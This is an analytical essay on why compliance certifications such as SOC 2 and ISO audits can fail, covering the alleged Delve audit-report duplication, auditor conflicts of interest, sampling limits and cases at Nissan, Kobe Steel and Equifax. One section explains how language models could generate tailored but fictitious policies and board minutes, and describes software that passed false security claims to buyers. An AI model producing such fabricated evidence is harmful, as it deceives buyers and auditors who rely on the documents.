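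Some customers were content. A reviewer on AWS Marketplace, where Delve sells its platform, wrote in February 2026 that automated evidence collection had eliminated manual screenshots, nearly the opposite of DeepDelver's experience. Scape, another customer, stated in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve, and that the question was whether anyone had properly verified them. The allegations, if true, make the reports worthless as evidence, but they don't prove that every customer was insecure.

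#### What has happened since

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April 2026. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes a Delve founder's statement that the company and Y Combinator had "parted ways". Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) reproduces what it describes as a leaked internal message, in which Y Combinator's head wrote that it had asked Delve to leave because founders must be able to trust one another. Captain Compliance promotes one of Delve's competitors, which is a reason for some caution about its account.

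Y Combinator may have broken with Delve over the audits, a software dispute or both, so the break is weaker evidence about the audits than it looks. It came days after a second DeepDelver post accused Delve of passing off another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own. Delve replied that the licence permits commercial use and that it had substantially rebuilt the software.

No court, regulator or accreditation body appears to have published a finding on the allegations, but at least one lawsuit names Delve as a defendant. ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reported in April on suits over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to help train AI. One of them names Delve because it had allegedly certified another company involved.

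The AICPA has addressed fast, cheap SOC 2 work in general. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* acknowledges that vendors' promises of "fast and easy" reports have raised doubts about credibility. In May 2026 the AICPA gave its peer reviewers guidance on the problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a firm may fail to design its work around each client's risks and end up with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Peer reviewers are to treat such an engagement as "nonconforming", meaning that it materially breaches professional standards. DeepDelver's counts, if they hold for the final reports, show almost exactly this kind of duplication.

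Delve also offered ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, and its AWS Marketplace listing includes it among the supported frameworks. DeepDelver alleges that the platform itself covered only four frameworks, and that Delve sent customers who wanted ISO/IEC 42001 to outside consultants who did the work by hand. If so, those customers may have received more tailored work than the SOC 2 customers did. There is no public evidence about the quality of any AI certificate obtained through Delve.

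### What language models change

DeepDelver used a plain text search to show how similar the reports were, and the AICPA also treats sameness as a warning sign in its guidance. Sameness was a useful sign because tailoring cost money. Rewriting 40 documents would take a consultant days or weeks per client, so one who skipped this work left the same sentences, and often the same mistakes, in every client's folder.

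A language model removes most of that cost. Given a company's website, its cloud provider and a list of its directors, a model can write a laptop policy that mentions the right products, a risk register about the company's own databases, and minutes of a board meeting that never happened, in which the named directors disagree about hiring. No two clients' documents would need to share a sentence, and an auditor would find them more convincing than Delve's.

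DeepDelver complained that Delve's platform had almost no AI in it, despite its marketing, and that customers got fixed text to accept. If that is right, the lack of AI made the reports so easy to compare. A platform that behaved the same way but used a good language model would leave far fewer traces.

Easily generated text also helps honest companies. The managers of the software company could describe to a model how they really handle backups and get back a procedure that fits, and that the staff might even recognise. Until now that took a good consultant. But an auditor who reads only the documents can't tell whether a procedure was written from what the staff do or from the clauses of the standard.

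Language models can also spread a false statement further than its author intended. Delve's software answered security questionnaires from prospective buyers. Delve and DeepDelver agree that it handled about 70% of one questionnaire, which Delve cites as proof that its AI worked. DeepDelver objects that the software took its answers from the template policies, so a buyer who had asked the supplier directly received claims about central laptop management, a 200-hour penetration test and regular backup drills, none of which existed.

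Investors are still funding the field. Dina (2026), in *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance*, reports that Comp AI, which sells compliance software built on AI agents, has raised $37.5 million in total and is moving into continuous monitoring. Such monitoring improves checks on anything software can read, such as whether encryption stayed on all year, but it can't show whether a manager thought about the risks before approving the list.

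There seems to be no published study of how many certified companies use language models to write their documents, or of whether auditors can tell. A fairly simple experiment would be to give experienced auditors a mixture of real and invented document sets and see how often they pick out the invented ones.

Comparing clients' reports may still catch careless cases if the reviewer compares facts rather than wording. A model that paraphrased the 259 Type II reports would have fixed the missing word, but every report would still have shown a company that kept all its customers, unless someone told the model to vary the results. A seller who knew about this check could vary the results as well as the wording.

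The auditor then has to look for evidence that the document's author didn't control. A penetration test should have an invoice, and the tester can confirm the dates. A board meeting leaves calendar entries, and two directors interviewed separately should remember roughly the same decisions. These checks take about as long as they did before language models, and a $6,000 package that includes two audits and a penetration test doesn't pay for many of them.

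## Who pays the auditor, and what competition does to strictness

Extra checks cost money, and the company that pays for them is the one that could fail the audit. The brass fittings company chooses its certification body, agrees the fee, and can move to a competitor if it dislikes the result. The certification body may therefore lose a client if its auditor reports that nobody has calibrated the gauges for years. If the auditor lets it pass, any harm from faulty fittings falls on the heating company and the people whose boilers leak, none of whom had a say in choosing the auditor.

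The harm can be far worse than a leak. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

This conflict of interest can influence an audit even if nobody takes a bribe. Much of an auditor's work consists of judgements that could reasonably go either way, such as whether a lapse is minor or major, or whether to check a few more orders. A certification body can favour the client slightly each time without its staff feeling dishonest.

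### What the impartiality rules forbid

Clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers impartiality. NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces the clause in full in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist it gives to certifiers applying for accreditation.

Most of the impartiality rules for certification bodies concern consultancy. A certification body may not offer management system consultancy, and neither may any other company it controls. It may not carry out internal audits for clients it certifies, and it must wait two years after auditing a company internally before certifying it. The same two-year gap is the accepted remedy when a client has taken advice from a consultancy with ties to the certification body. An individual who advised a client must also stay off its audits for two years. A certification body can hire freelance auditors,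 but it can't outsource its audits to a consulting firm.

The clause also restricts marketing. A certification body may not market its services as linked with a consultant's, or suggest that certification would be "simpler, easier, faster or less expensive" if a client used a particular consultant. If a consultant makes such a claim about a certification body, that body must get it corrected. The rule seems meant to prevent arrangements like a compliance platform that writes a client's policies and offers a certificate in the same package, at least if the platform counts as a consultant. But the rule binds only the certification body, because accreditation bodies have no authority over a software company.

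None of this stops the client from choosing and paying its own auditor. *Audit fees and auditor independence* (Dogui, Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2014) quotes the 2006 edition of the standard, which describes payment by the client as "a potential threat to impartiality". The certification body has to examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure doesn't compromise its decisions. Clause 5.2 doesn't limit how many years a client can stay with the same certification body, or how much of that body's income can come from one client. It mentions commissions for bringing in new clients as a possible threat but doesn't ban them. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers, adds stricter rules on consultancy but doesn't change the payment arrangements.

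The rules are reasonably good at keeping auditors from assessing their own work. They do much less about a certification body's interest in collecting next year's fee, which exists even if the body has never advised anyone.

### When leniency pays

Suppose a certification body has 2,000 clients. It can save 500 per client, or 1 million a year, by cutting every audit short and overlooking the problems a full audit would have found. Honest certification earns it a profit of 300,000 a year, and a buyer would pay about ten times that for the business, so its accreditation is worth roughly 3 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the financial incentive that an accreditation body has to counter.

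On average, leniency pays unless the yearly chance of losing the accreditation exceeds one third, because only then does that chance multiplied by 3 million come to more than 1 million. More generally, let G be the yearly gain from leniency, V the value of the accreditation, and p the yearly chance that leniency leads to its loss. A certification body that cares only about money will stay strict if p × V is greater than G.

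One third is a very high chance. Suppose the accreditation body catches one lenient certifier in five each year, withdraws accreditation from half of them and gives the rest time to improve. The yearly chance of losing accreditation is then 10%, so the expected loss from leniency is 300,000, against a gain of 1 million. At that rate, only a certifier whose accreditation was worth more than 10 million would expect to lose money by being lenient.

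Price competition makes this worse because a certifier with thin margins has less to lose. If competition halves the profit on honest work to 150,000, the accreditation is worth only 1.5 million and the chance of losing it would have to exceed two thirds. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a related argument by the economists Becker and Stigler (1974) that people on higher wages will be less corrupt as long as somebody supervises them.

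The calculation leaves out conscience, which surely matters to many auditors, and damage to a certifier's reputation, which can drive away clients even if the certifier keeps its accreditation.

Reputation can keep a certifier strict only if clients will pay more for its certificates, and they will do that only if their own customers value those certificates. Those customers have to find out when a certificate was undeserved, connect it with the certifier, and trust the certifier's other certificates less afterwards. A car manufacturer with its own inspectors and hundreds of certified suppliers might well do this. A heating company with one leaking fitting can't tell whether the auditor missed something or the machinist made a one-off mistake. The recognition arrangement probably weakens the incentive to be strict further, because a customer who accepts every accredited certificate gives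 suppliers no reason to pay extra for a strict certifier.

Clients know how strict their own audit was, and they talk to one another. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor who depends on being hired again has a reason to become known for leniency. They expect reputation to do more to keep reports reliable in markets with only a few audit firms, but add that in the United States even very concentrated markets have failed to do so without oversight.

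### Changing who hires the auditor

The best evidence on whether this matters in practice comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that are likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator.

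The system had some decent safeguards on paper. Auditors needed the regulator's approval, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, whereas clause 5.2 sets no such limit. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

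In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for 233 plants, chosen at random from 473. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors, who did not know that the researchers would back-check some of their work too.

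| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 240 | 233 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | about 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

At the plants that hired their own auditor, the auditors reported 7% of soot and dust readings as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

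Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new arrangement than at a plant that had hired it. This difference is hard to explain if auditors are simply either honest or dishonest, so it is doubtful that the task is to remove the dishonest ones.

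The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants (standard deviations allow different pollutants to be combined). Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the drop is less certain than the change in reporting because a few extremely dirty comparison plants affect the estimate considerably. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

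The experiment can't show which part of the new arrangement caused its effects, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Better-paid auditors could pocket the extra money if nobody checked their readings. Back-checks would deter them only weakly if plants kept rehiring lenient auditors, and random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. The pollution auditors reported at these plants had been falling from season to season, but it jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began.

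### More competitors, more passes

Competition usually gives customers more of what they want, and an inspector's customers want to pass.

New York State requires car owners to have their cars' emissions tested, and licenses private stations, mostly repair shops, to do it. The state fixes the price, so stations can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. During the study period, a test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. A repair shop that loses a customer also loses their servicing and repairs, which are worth far more than the test fee.

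Each additional station within a fifth of a mile raised a car's chance of passing by somewhat under a tenth of a percentage point. The effect is larger relative to the 7% of cars that failed. The researchers calculated that, with one more competitor, about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor seems to have had the largest effect, around three times the average.

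Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area, because stations in busy areas might pass more cars for innocent reasons, such as seeing newer cars. They then looked for patterns that only leniency would explain. Nearby competitors made no difference to stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so had no customers to lose. The effect of competition was clear for cars from before the 2001 model year, which a mechanic could more easily manipulate into passing, and practically absent for newer ones. It was also absent for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

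New stations responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. Where they had no competitor nearby, they were a little stricter than the rest. Four in ten new stations closed within a year, so many had little to lose, and under the deterrence condition such a business should take more risks. The risk of losing a licence was fairly small in any case. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of stations, some undercover, and revoked 66 licences. That is less than 1% of stations in a year, although the chance was presumably higher for a station that was cheating.

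Competition can't account for most of the leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of an older kind of test, which estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Each extra competitor adds one car in 100, which is modest by comparison. A garage with no competitor nearby still has a reason to be lenient, because it wants its customers to come back.

Studies of credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, have had similar findings. Bennett and colleagues cite one that found ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Duflo and colleagues cite another that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

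Competition doesn't have to make auditors less strict. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Both conditions could hold to some extent in certification. A certification body that knows medical devices well can compete on that knowledge, and most auditors would presumably find it harder to ignore a locked fire exit than an overdue calibration record. But many clients want only a certificate and see little difference between accredited certifiers.

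### Payment, familiarity and training

Short, Toffel and Hugill studied audits that are closer to ISO audits than measurements such as car tests and pollution readings are, because the auditors walk around a factory, talk to people and read records. One of the world's largest companies doing such audits gave the researchers data on 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers of clothes, toys, electronics and other goods followed codes of conduct set by their customers on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety.

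Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. When the supplier or its agent paid, they reported 8% fewer than when the buyer paid, or about 5.9. The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so the difference doesn't come from better factories being more likely to pay for their own audits. It could still come from factories improving around the time they started paying. This is less likely because, according to the auditing company, the buyers nearly always decided who would pay and didn't base the decision on a supplier's record. No one back-checked the audits, so nobody knows how many violations the auditors missed in either case.

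The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the auditing company worked for the buyer even when the supplier paid the bill, and had to keep the buyer satisfied to win more work. If so, the power to replace the auditor matters more than who pays, and an ISO client normally has that power as well as paying the bill.

Some of the other differences had little to do with money. Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. All-male teams reported fewer than all-female or mixed teams. Teams with better-trained auditors reported more, by about one violation for every seven training courses, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may grow friendly with the managers or may check the same things as last time. An auditor who visits the brass fittings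 company every year could easily do either without thinking about the fee.

### What certifiers say in their defence

Dogui and colleagues interviewed 36 people involved in ISO 14001 certification in Canada, including auditors, managers of certification bodies, consultants, and assessors from the accreditation body. About 55%, including all 15 auditors, said that payment by the client did not harm auditors' independence, and some of them thought it helped. About 25% saw a threat, although they mostly described it as a possibility and gave few examples.

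Leniency in New York car testing increased with competition, even though the fee was the same for a pass or a fail, nearly all inspectors earned hourly wages, and bribes to individual inspectors appear to have been rare. Bennett and colleagues conclude that leniency was mainly a decision by the station, citing evidence that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new employer. Auditors, who are not neutral on this subject, point to similar conditions in certification. They argue that the client pays the certification body and not the auditor, who earns the same whatever the result and takes no part in negotiating the fee. They also argue that the client pays for an audit, whether or not it ends in a certificate. The New York evidence suggests that these conditions may not prevent competition from making audits more lenient.

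Some clients do want a thorough audit because they want to improve, as some respondents argued. One auditor said that companies often ask for "the straight goods". Some evidence from Gujarat also suggests that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But a company that wants the truth will probably choose a strict certifier anyway, and the conflict of interest matters most with companies that don't want the truth.

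The certifiers' main reply is that reputation and accreditation restrain them. About 30% of those interviewed pointed to the profession's ethical rules and to the accreditation body that enforces them. This is fairly persuasive for a large international certifier, because no single client matters much to its income and a scandal in one country could cost it business in many others. It is less persuasive for a small certifier that competes on price and whose name means nothing to buyers. Oversight alone also did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat or New York, where the authorities could withdraw their licences too. One of the Canadian assessors said that accreditation bodies face the same "dilemma", because they make money from the certification bodies they judge.

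In the interviews, a freelance auditor estimated that certifiers stretch the limits of what is acceptable in about 30% of cases, and said that some do so to keep the client. Two thirds of the auditors who discussed how strict they were acknowledged that it depended partly on the client's size and resources. They went easier on small companies because they felt these couldn't afford an elaborate system, and one compared this to adapting a hospital patient's treatment to the case. The leniency is well meant, but a small electroplating shop can pollute more than a large office, and its certificate doesn't show that the auditor made allowances.

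The interviews are weak evidence of how auditors behave. They record what people were willing to tell researchers about their own trade, and other respondents had recommended most of those people. Research on financial auditors, who have a similar relationship with their clients, is also mixed. Dogui and colleagues cite a study that found no link between an auditor's dependence on a client's fees and its willingness to qualify its opinion of the accounts.

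### How far the results apply to management systems

There seems to be no experiment like Gujarat's with ISO certifiers, and no study of whether they become more lenient as competitors enter the market. The argument for applying the results to them is that here too the client chooses and pays the inspector, and can hire a different one next time.

Unlike the businesses in New York, certification bodies are free to compete on price, so they have less need to compete on leniency. But auditors in Gujarat could also set their own prices, and competition drove fees below the cost of the work. Most of what a certification body sells is its auditors' time, so a very cheap certificate usually means a short audit.

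An ISO audit also seldom ends in outright failure, because a company can usually correct its nonconformities and still get the certificate. A strict auditor therefore makes extra work for most clients but doesn't keep them from being certified, so they have less reason to shop around than the owner of a failing car. But leniency is also harder to see, because an auditor may grade a major nonconformity as minor, which won't show up in a pass rate.

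Leniency is also harder to prove in a management system audit than in a pollution audit. An engineering college can measure the same chimney ten days after the auditor and compare the two numbers. A second auditor at the brass fittings company would pick different orders and speak to different machinists, and might honestly reach a different conclusion. A lenient auditor is therefore less likely to be caught, which by the deterrence condition makes leniency more attractive. Back-checks, which worked well for pollution, would probably settle fewer disputes about management systems. So the Gujarat experiment is better evidence that certifiers have the same problem than that the same remedy would work for them.

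The effect on the companies themselves is the hardest to apply to certification. The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because a regulator read the reports and could cut off their electricity. A certified company faces a comparable threat only if losing the certificate would also mean losing customers. If customers check the certificate only when they sign the contract, a stricter auditor may not change much about how the company works.

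## What an audit can and cannot detect

Even a strict auditor with no stake in the fee sees only a small part of a company's work. The auditor comes for a few days, usually on a date the client knows, and looks at a sample of the records.

### How many days the rules allow

Certification bodies calculate the length of quality and environmental audits using MD 5, the IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023). Global ACI has since reissued it as TECH-3-004, which UKAS (2026) lists among documents with "no substantive change to text". The figures for audit time may still change, because the IAF also handed Global ACI an unfinished revision.

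The calculation of audit time starts from headcount. The certification body counts everyone who works within the scope, on every shift, and converts part-timers to full-time staff, so 30 people on four-hour days count as 15. It may count fewer people where many do the same repetitive job. It then looks up the total days for Stage 1 and Stage 2 in a table and adjusts them for the client's circumstances. For a quality audit, risk depends on what happens if the product fails. Food and aircraft are high risk, fabricated metal products are medium, and clothing is low.

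| Staff | Quality audit (days) | Quality audit after the largest reduction | Environmental audit (days) | Staff per day of quality audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 3 | 3 to 7 | 10 |
| 150 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.5 to 12 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 9 | 7 to 19 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 15.5 | 14 to 34 | 455 |

The environmental figures vary so much because a head office has few environmental effects to examine and a chemical works has many. Reductions can't exceed 30% of the table value, and the third column shows the result rounded to the nearest half day.

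The audit time for the brass fittings company, which has 40 people, starts at four days. The certification body may shorten this because the company makes parts to its customers' drawings and isn't responsible for design. It may also shorten the audit if the company has a mature management system or is highly automated, or if it already knows the company. Together these reductions could bring the audit down to three days. But if the fittings carry gas, the certification body might class them with gas equipment, which is high risk and normally needs more time than the table gives.

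An audit day is eight hours, and the certification body can't reduce the number of days by scheduling longer ones. Normally at least 80% of the time must be spent on the audit itself, and the rest on planning and writing the report. The yearly surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the first audit, and recertification about two thirds. With no reductions, the fittings company would get about seven days of auditing in its first three years, while its employees would work roughly 26,000 days.

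Auditors spend far less time per employee at large companies than at small ones. This is partly reasonable, since a thousand people may all follow one procedure, but it also leaves more of the company unexamined.

The rules leave room for judgement, and UKAS's *IAF MD5*, a bulletin on the 2015 edition, pointed out inconsistencies in how certification bodies applied them. Information security audits have their own table in ISO/IEC 27006, but European Accreditation's *Question 35.3 ISO 27001 ISMS calculation of audit time* (2018) confirms that the calculation also starts from headcount across all shifts.

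The certification body has to give its calculation of audit time to the client, and to the accreditation body if asked. A buyer has no right to see it, but a buyer who knows roughly how many people a supplier employs can look up the expected audit time in the table and ask the supplier how long the auditor stayed. One day is far too short for the first audit of a factory with 150 workers.

### What a sample can find

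Suppose 5% of the fittings company's inspection records are defective, meaning that a test result is missing or the wrong person signed. An auditor who picks 20 records at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one defective record, because the chance that all 20 are fine is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In general, if a share d of the records in a large pile is defective and the auditor picks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one defective record is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

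| Share of records defective | 10 records | 20 records | 59 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 45% |

So a small sample usually reveals a practice that has broken down but often misses an occasional lapse. If 1% of records were defective, the auditor would need to check 299 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect. At five minutes each, that would take about three of the four days, and the auditor has to cover more than inspection records.

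Later visits help if the problem persists. If 5% of records are defective and the auditor samples 20 at the first audit and seven at each of the next two, the chance of finding at least one defective record rises to 83%.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every defect in the records sampled. An auditor who misses half of them has a 40% chance of finding at least one in 20 records, instead of 64%. The defects must also be spread evenly across the records. If they all come from the night shift and the auditor takes only day-shift records, the chance is zero however many records the auditor reads. MD 5 allows this, because a quality or environmental audit has to cover at least one shift, and the certification body can leave out the others if it documents its reasons.

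The chance is also zero if the client picks the records. A quality manager who offers to pull a few files may only be trying to save time, but the auditor then sees only the company's best files. The auditor can easily avoid this by asking for the full list of orders and choosing which ones to check.

Random sampling doesn't help an auditor detect a forged record that looks perfect, such as a passing result for a pressure test that the machinist skipped. Only outside evidence, such as the test machine's log, would expose the forgery.

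### Announced visits and remote audits

Clients normally know when the auditor is coming. This is reasonable, since the people who run the system have to be there and a small company can't spare them without warning. But notice also gives a company time to fill in missing records and decide who will be on the shop floor that day, though not to repair years of neglect.

Auditors can also do part of an audit by video. MD 5 lets certification bodies count remote work towards the length of the audit if they follow MD 4, a document on remote techniques. The IAF issued a new edition in January 2025 that applied from 30 January 2026, and Global ACI has since taken it over. For occupational health and safety audits, MD 5 limits remote work to reading documents and interviewing people, and rules it out for checking how a company controls its processes and risks. It sets no such limit for quality or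 environmental audits.

When a factory is audited by video call, the client holds the camera, so the auditor can ask to see the gauge on the bench but can't notice the one in the drawer or overhear two machinists talking about the new procedure. This matters much less for the software company with 30 employees, because most of the evidence is on a screen. Remote access can even improve the sample if the auditor searches the live ticket system instead of receiving a folder of screenshots. A short call with the night shift also costs less than a night visit. It seems sensible to judge a remote audit by who controls what the auditor sees, and far more can be kept out of view in a factory than in a software company.

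### When the certifier skips the work

All this assumes that the auditor turns up and stays. On 18 September 2026, China's market regulator published a set of cases in which certification bodies had cut corners (李, 2026, *斩断虚假认证黑色产业链！市场监管总局公布6起典型案例*). Four clearly concern management systems, and a fifth probably does, although the announcement doesn't name the standard.

The worst certifier was Beijing Haihang Shidai. It issued certificates without making the required site visits and forged the audit files. It also shortened audits, worked outside its approved scope, and left certificates in force after clients had stopped meeting the requirements. The Beijing regulator revoked its licence, confiscated 4,180,900 yuan of illegal income and fined it 311,000 yuan.

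The main penalty was the loss of the licence. The fine came to only about 7% of the illegal income. If the regulator had imposed only financial penalties, a certifier could have expected to profit from doing the same thing unless it thought its chance of being caught was above 90%.

Tianzhun, a certifier investigated in Shanxi province, cut audit days for a quality audit on the grounds that its auditors were experienced and efficient. It also held Stage 1 off-site because the client was switching from another certifier and had a mature system. China's certification rules don't permit either change on those grounds. MD 5 does allow a shorter audit for a mature system, but it doesn't list an auditor's speed as a reason. Tianzhun earned 5,000 yuan from the work and paid a fine of 70,000 yuan.

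Henan Qijian issued 28 quality certificates to 10 companies after sending audit teams that lacked the expertise to assess the companies' business. Nine of the certificates were revoked, and the other 19 remained in place after supplementary audits.

The case of Oulisi, in Jiangxi province, shows how leniency appears in an audit file. Its client, a cable and electrical equipment company, couldn't produce an independent test report for its product. Oulisi accepted a letter promising to correct this and granted the certificate without checking. The client also lacked the environmental impact documents required by law, and Oulisi recorded this as a "suggestion for improvement". Oulisi's illegal income from the job was 2,100 yuan (about $300), too little to pay for much auditing.

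In the fifth case, the lead auditor of a Shenzhen certifier left a surveillance audit before visiting key parts of the site. The certifier forged meeting records to hide this and reported false data to the regulator's platform. During the investigation, it altered old data to make it look as if it had done a supplementary audit, and published videos attacking the case. This certifier also lost its licence.

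The regulator chose these cases as examples, so they don't show how common such conduct is. But they support with official findings what the interviewees in China had offered as opinion a decade earlier. State inspectors uncovered all five cases, which was possible because Chinese certifiers need a government licence. In most countries no public authority has a comparable right to open a certifier's files.

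### Nissan

Genuine audits can fail too. In September 2017, Japan's transport ministry found that unqualified staff at a Nissan group plant were carrying out the final inspection that every car for the Japanese market must pass. Nissan hired a law firm to investigate, and Nissan's *Report summary of final vehicle inspection issue at plants in Japan* (2017) describes what the firm found at five plants.

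Trainees did much of the inspecting and signed off the cars with name stamps borrowed from qualified inspectors. Some plants kept a ledger of who had borrowed which stamp. The practice was normal at many of the plants by the 1990s, and may have existed at one since 1979. Some trainees also received the answers along with their qualifying exam.

According to the report, when ISO auditors came, foremen moved the trainees to other jobs or gave them qualified inspectors' badges to wear. They did the same for the ministry's regular audits and for those from Nissan's headquarters. An auditor who watched the line would have seen people with inspectors' badges doing the required tests.

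Nissan's plants held ISO 9001 certificates for making cars. According to Xinhua's *Japan's Nissan loses ISO certificates for domestic production* (2017), the certification body, the Japan Gas Appliances Inspection Association, rechecked the plants after the scandal broke. On 31 October it revoked the certificates of six domestic plants for cars sold in Japan, but left those for export production in place. The distinction makes some sense, because the inspection rule applies only to cars for the Japanese market. But the people who had hidden the trainees worked in the same plants, so a foreign buyer might reasonably have wondered whether they had hidden other problems too.

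Some of the evidence was already in the plants' records. The plants had few inspectors to spare, and some had nobody to stand in when one was absent. An auditor who compared the stamps on a week of inspection sheets with the attendance records might well have found cars stamped in the name of an inspector who was on holiday, but there is no sign that anyone tried this.

### Kobe Steel

Kobe Steel, a large Japanese metals producer, admitted in October 2017 that it had shipped products with falsified data. It said about 500 customers had received them (Obayashi and Sheldrick, 2017, *Kobe Steel's Hatano plant to lose all JIS certifications*).

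The company's own report, Kobe Steel (2017), explains that staff changed the test result when a batch of aluminium or copper missed the specification. At some plants, the person entering the data typed a false figure, and at others the quality assurance or manufacturing department altered figures already in the system. Seven of the cases in the aluminium and copper business involved several departments or direct supervisors and had gone on for more than five years.

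Kobe Steel found the problem by checking a single year of shipments. It compared the test reports it had sent to customers with the raw test data, and customers' specifications with its own testing instructions. This simple check exposed conduct that had lasted for years. However, it would miss a figure that someone falsified on entry, because that figure would match the report, and one plant interfered with the inspection.

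There seems to be no public account of what the ISO auditors saw at these plants, but they could have found two weaknesses without anyone confessing. Quality assurance staff were in the same department as the people whose work they were supposed to check, which an auditor could have learned from an organisation chart. Some staff were also authorised to change test results after entry, which an auditor could have learned by asking who had permission to edit the data.

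In November 2017, the Japan Quality Assurance Organization withdrew the ISO 9001 certificate of the Hatano copper tube plant. The plant also lost its JIS marks, which certify products under a Japanese national standard. Autofile's *Kobe Steel plant loses last quality badge* adds that three other copper and aluminium plants had their ISO 9001 certificates suspended that month.

In a similar case four years later, Lloyd's Register withdrew Mitsubishi Electric's certificate for railcar air conditioning (Mitsubishi Electric, 2021), and Bureau Veritas suspended the certificates of the company's Nagoya Works over improper quality control.

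### Equifax

In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of more than 140 million people from Equifax, an American credit reporting company, through a software flaw that the company hadn't patched. The Cloud Security Alliance lists ISO/IEC 27001 among several certifications that Equifax held at the time.

Equifax's ISO certificate came from EY CertifyPoint, a subsidiary of the firm that audited Equifax's accounts. BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended* calls this a possible conflict of interest. The suspension came after the breach, and Equifax later announced that it had regained all its ISO certifications.

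The most important fact, the scope of the certificate, doesn't seem to be public. If the certificate covered only one data centre or one line of business, the auditors may have had no reason to look at the system the hackers entered.

A breach alone doesn't prove that the audit was poor. If the system was within the scope, whether the audit should have caught the patching problem depends largely on how widespread it was. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and one lacks a critical patch. A random sample of 20 has a 2% chance of including that server, and an auditor couldn't reasonably promise to do better. But if 100 servers lacked the patch, the same sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

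### The defence, and what it leaves

Auditors can reasonably reply to cases like Nissan's that a management system audit is designed to check, with the client's cooperation, whether a system works, not to uncover deliberate deception. The auditor has a few days and no power to search a desk or compel an answer. It would be strange to expect an ISO auditor to catch what Nissan's foremen hid for years from the ministry and the company's own headquarters. The report concluded that the managers in charge of quality at the plants did not know about it either.

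This is a good defence of the individual auditor, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It doesn't help the Chinese certifiers, because nobody deceived their auditors, and nobody appears to have shown that Equifax deceived its auditors. Even at Nissan and Kobe Steel, the deception left traces in ordinary documents. Who can change a test result after entry is a normal record-keeping question, which an auditor can ask without suspecting anybody.

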